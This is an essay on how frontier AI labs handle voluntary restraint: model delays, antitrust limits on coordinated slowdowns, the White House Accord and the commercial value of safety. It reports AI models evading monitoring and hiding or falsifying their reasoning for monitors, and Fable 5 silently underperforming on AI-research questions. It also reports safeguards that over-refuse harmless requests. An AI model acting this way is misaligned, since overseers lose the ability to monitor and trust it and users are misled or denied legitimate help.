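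Anthropic's restriction comes close to a sacrifice. The company chose it freely, cited the danger to others as its reason, and passed up sales it could probably have made. But the restriction was short, and announcing it brought the company much attention. Later restrictions are less informative because the government was involved. In June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

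### The delay of Astra and the doubts of staff

OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, that August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this risk and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, so it could end such a halt by writing the standards itself.

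On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had given that rating. OpenAI released it two days later, with its most powerful hacking abilities initially reserved for trusted testers, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The release came only 16 days after the company announced its pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last as long as a lab needs to meet a reasonable safety standard, so a short one isn't necessarily a token gesture. But Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI had met such a standard.

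By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

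OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot establish what most employees think. But they know things that outsiders cannot learn, because the models are unreleased. Meta's well-being teams were in much the same position in 2020, and their documents became public only through a leak and lawsuits. Anthropic's reply also weakens the case for the compromise some employees favour, which is to reserve the strongest models for internal use. A lab that did this would lose some sales but would still be running the models it could not control.

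### Agreeing to slow down together

According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, all the leading labs signed a letter in 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic has called for a worldwide, synchronised way to slow development. Turning such statements into an agreement could violate US antitrust law. A company can decide on its own to release fewer products, but competitors who agree to do so together may be acting as a cartel.

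A good purpose is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

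On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The labs' behaviour that summer fits the claim poorly. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic said it did not need one, and both released new models within weeks. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the kind of public commitment that might reassure a rival.

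In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution is justified because a joint pause would let all the labs save on training, which costs them enormous sums, while customers kept paying the same subscriptions. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the labs had paused to fix a dangerous model or to protect profits.

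Guidance would probably be enough for some kinds of cooperation, such as sharing test methods or warnings about incidents, because these don't limit what anyone sells. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level would directly limit what labs sell. Labs that want such a limit would face less legal risk if a government imposed it, and it would then also bind companies that don't want it.

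Any such rule needs something that rivals can measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as part of the answer, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but labs could compare their results only if they used the same text, and a model can learn dangerous skills in later training without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests and hasn't set an exact threshold. It also says that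 pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, but doesn't say by how much.

### The White House Accord

The closest thing AI companies have to a common rule is voluntary. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

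| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who verifies | Effect of a new entrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Meta, by court judgment | Independent auditor | Can end the stricter phase once it has enough teenage users |
| OpenAI's clause | OpenAI, by its own policy | OpenAI | Can lower the floor for OpenAI's safeguards |
| Anthropic's conditional delays | Anthropic, by its own policy | Anthropic | Can end the duty to delay |
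| Antitrust waiver | Nobody, since it only permits talks | Depends on what the labs agree | Free to stay out |
| White House Accord | Signatories, voluntarily | Auditors the companies hire | Free to stay out |

The Accord improves on the labs' own policies by adding outside auditors. Unlike Meta's settlement, it is not backed by a court, and the December commitments cover safety teams and audits but do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. The commitments should therefore require little sacrifice from the signatories, which makes compliance more likely but also makes it less likely to prevent a dangerous release. Better information could still help, because a lab that knew its rivals' safeguards were sound would have less reason to fear that its own restraint was pointless. Anthropic's second promise to delay depends on that kind of evidence.

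### Whether safety sells

If customers preferred safer models, labs would not need agreements. The main evidence for such a preference is Anthropic's rise. Its annualised revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026 while it presented itself as the more cautious company, and it could charge twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models despite Fable 5's restrictions. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that this caution also has a commercial side, because competitors soon copy leading models by training cheaper ones on the leading models' answers. Fable 5's safeguards also diverted requests made for this purpose, so a rule that Anthropic presents as a safeguard protects its business as well.

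Safety can also help a lab keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems. Skilled researchers are scarce, so the risk of losing them may influence a lab more than any customer's opinion.

But the safety that business customers pay for mostly protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures. It gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger write malware, and it loses time whenever a safety filter blocks its own security team by mistake. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing after the company dropped its promise to pause, so customers do not seem to have punished it.

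They did object to safeguards that affected their own use. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers to some questions about AI research without telling the user, which Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model to notify people instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In September, Anthropic released new versions in response to complaints about refusals, cost and data storage. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the safeguards would trigger 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often in some users' cybersecurity sessions.

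These percentages do not show that the models became more dangerous. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 of them but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 10,094 requests in total, 9,999 of them by mistake. Anthropic could cut that total by 85% and still catch all 95, or it could make the same cut while letting some of the 95 through. Customers would welcome either change, since they notice only the mistakes.

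OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, and Anthropic has since done so. They had to convince investors that they would grow quickly and governments that they would be careful. OpenAI, which had declared a "Code Orange" over slowing growth in 2025, was the more cautious of the two that August and September. A lab's reputation for safety is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will be the next to hold back.
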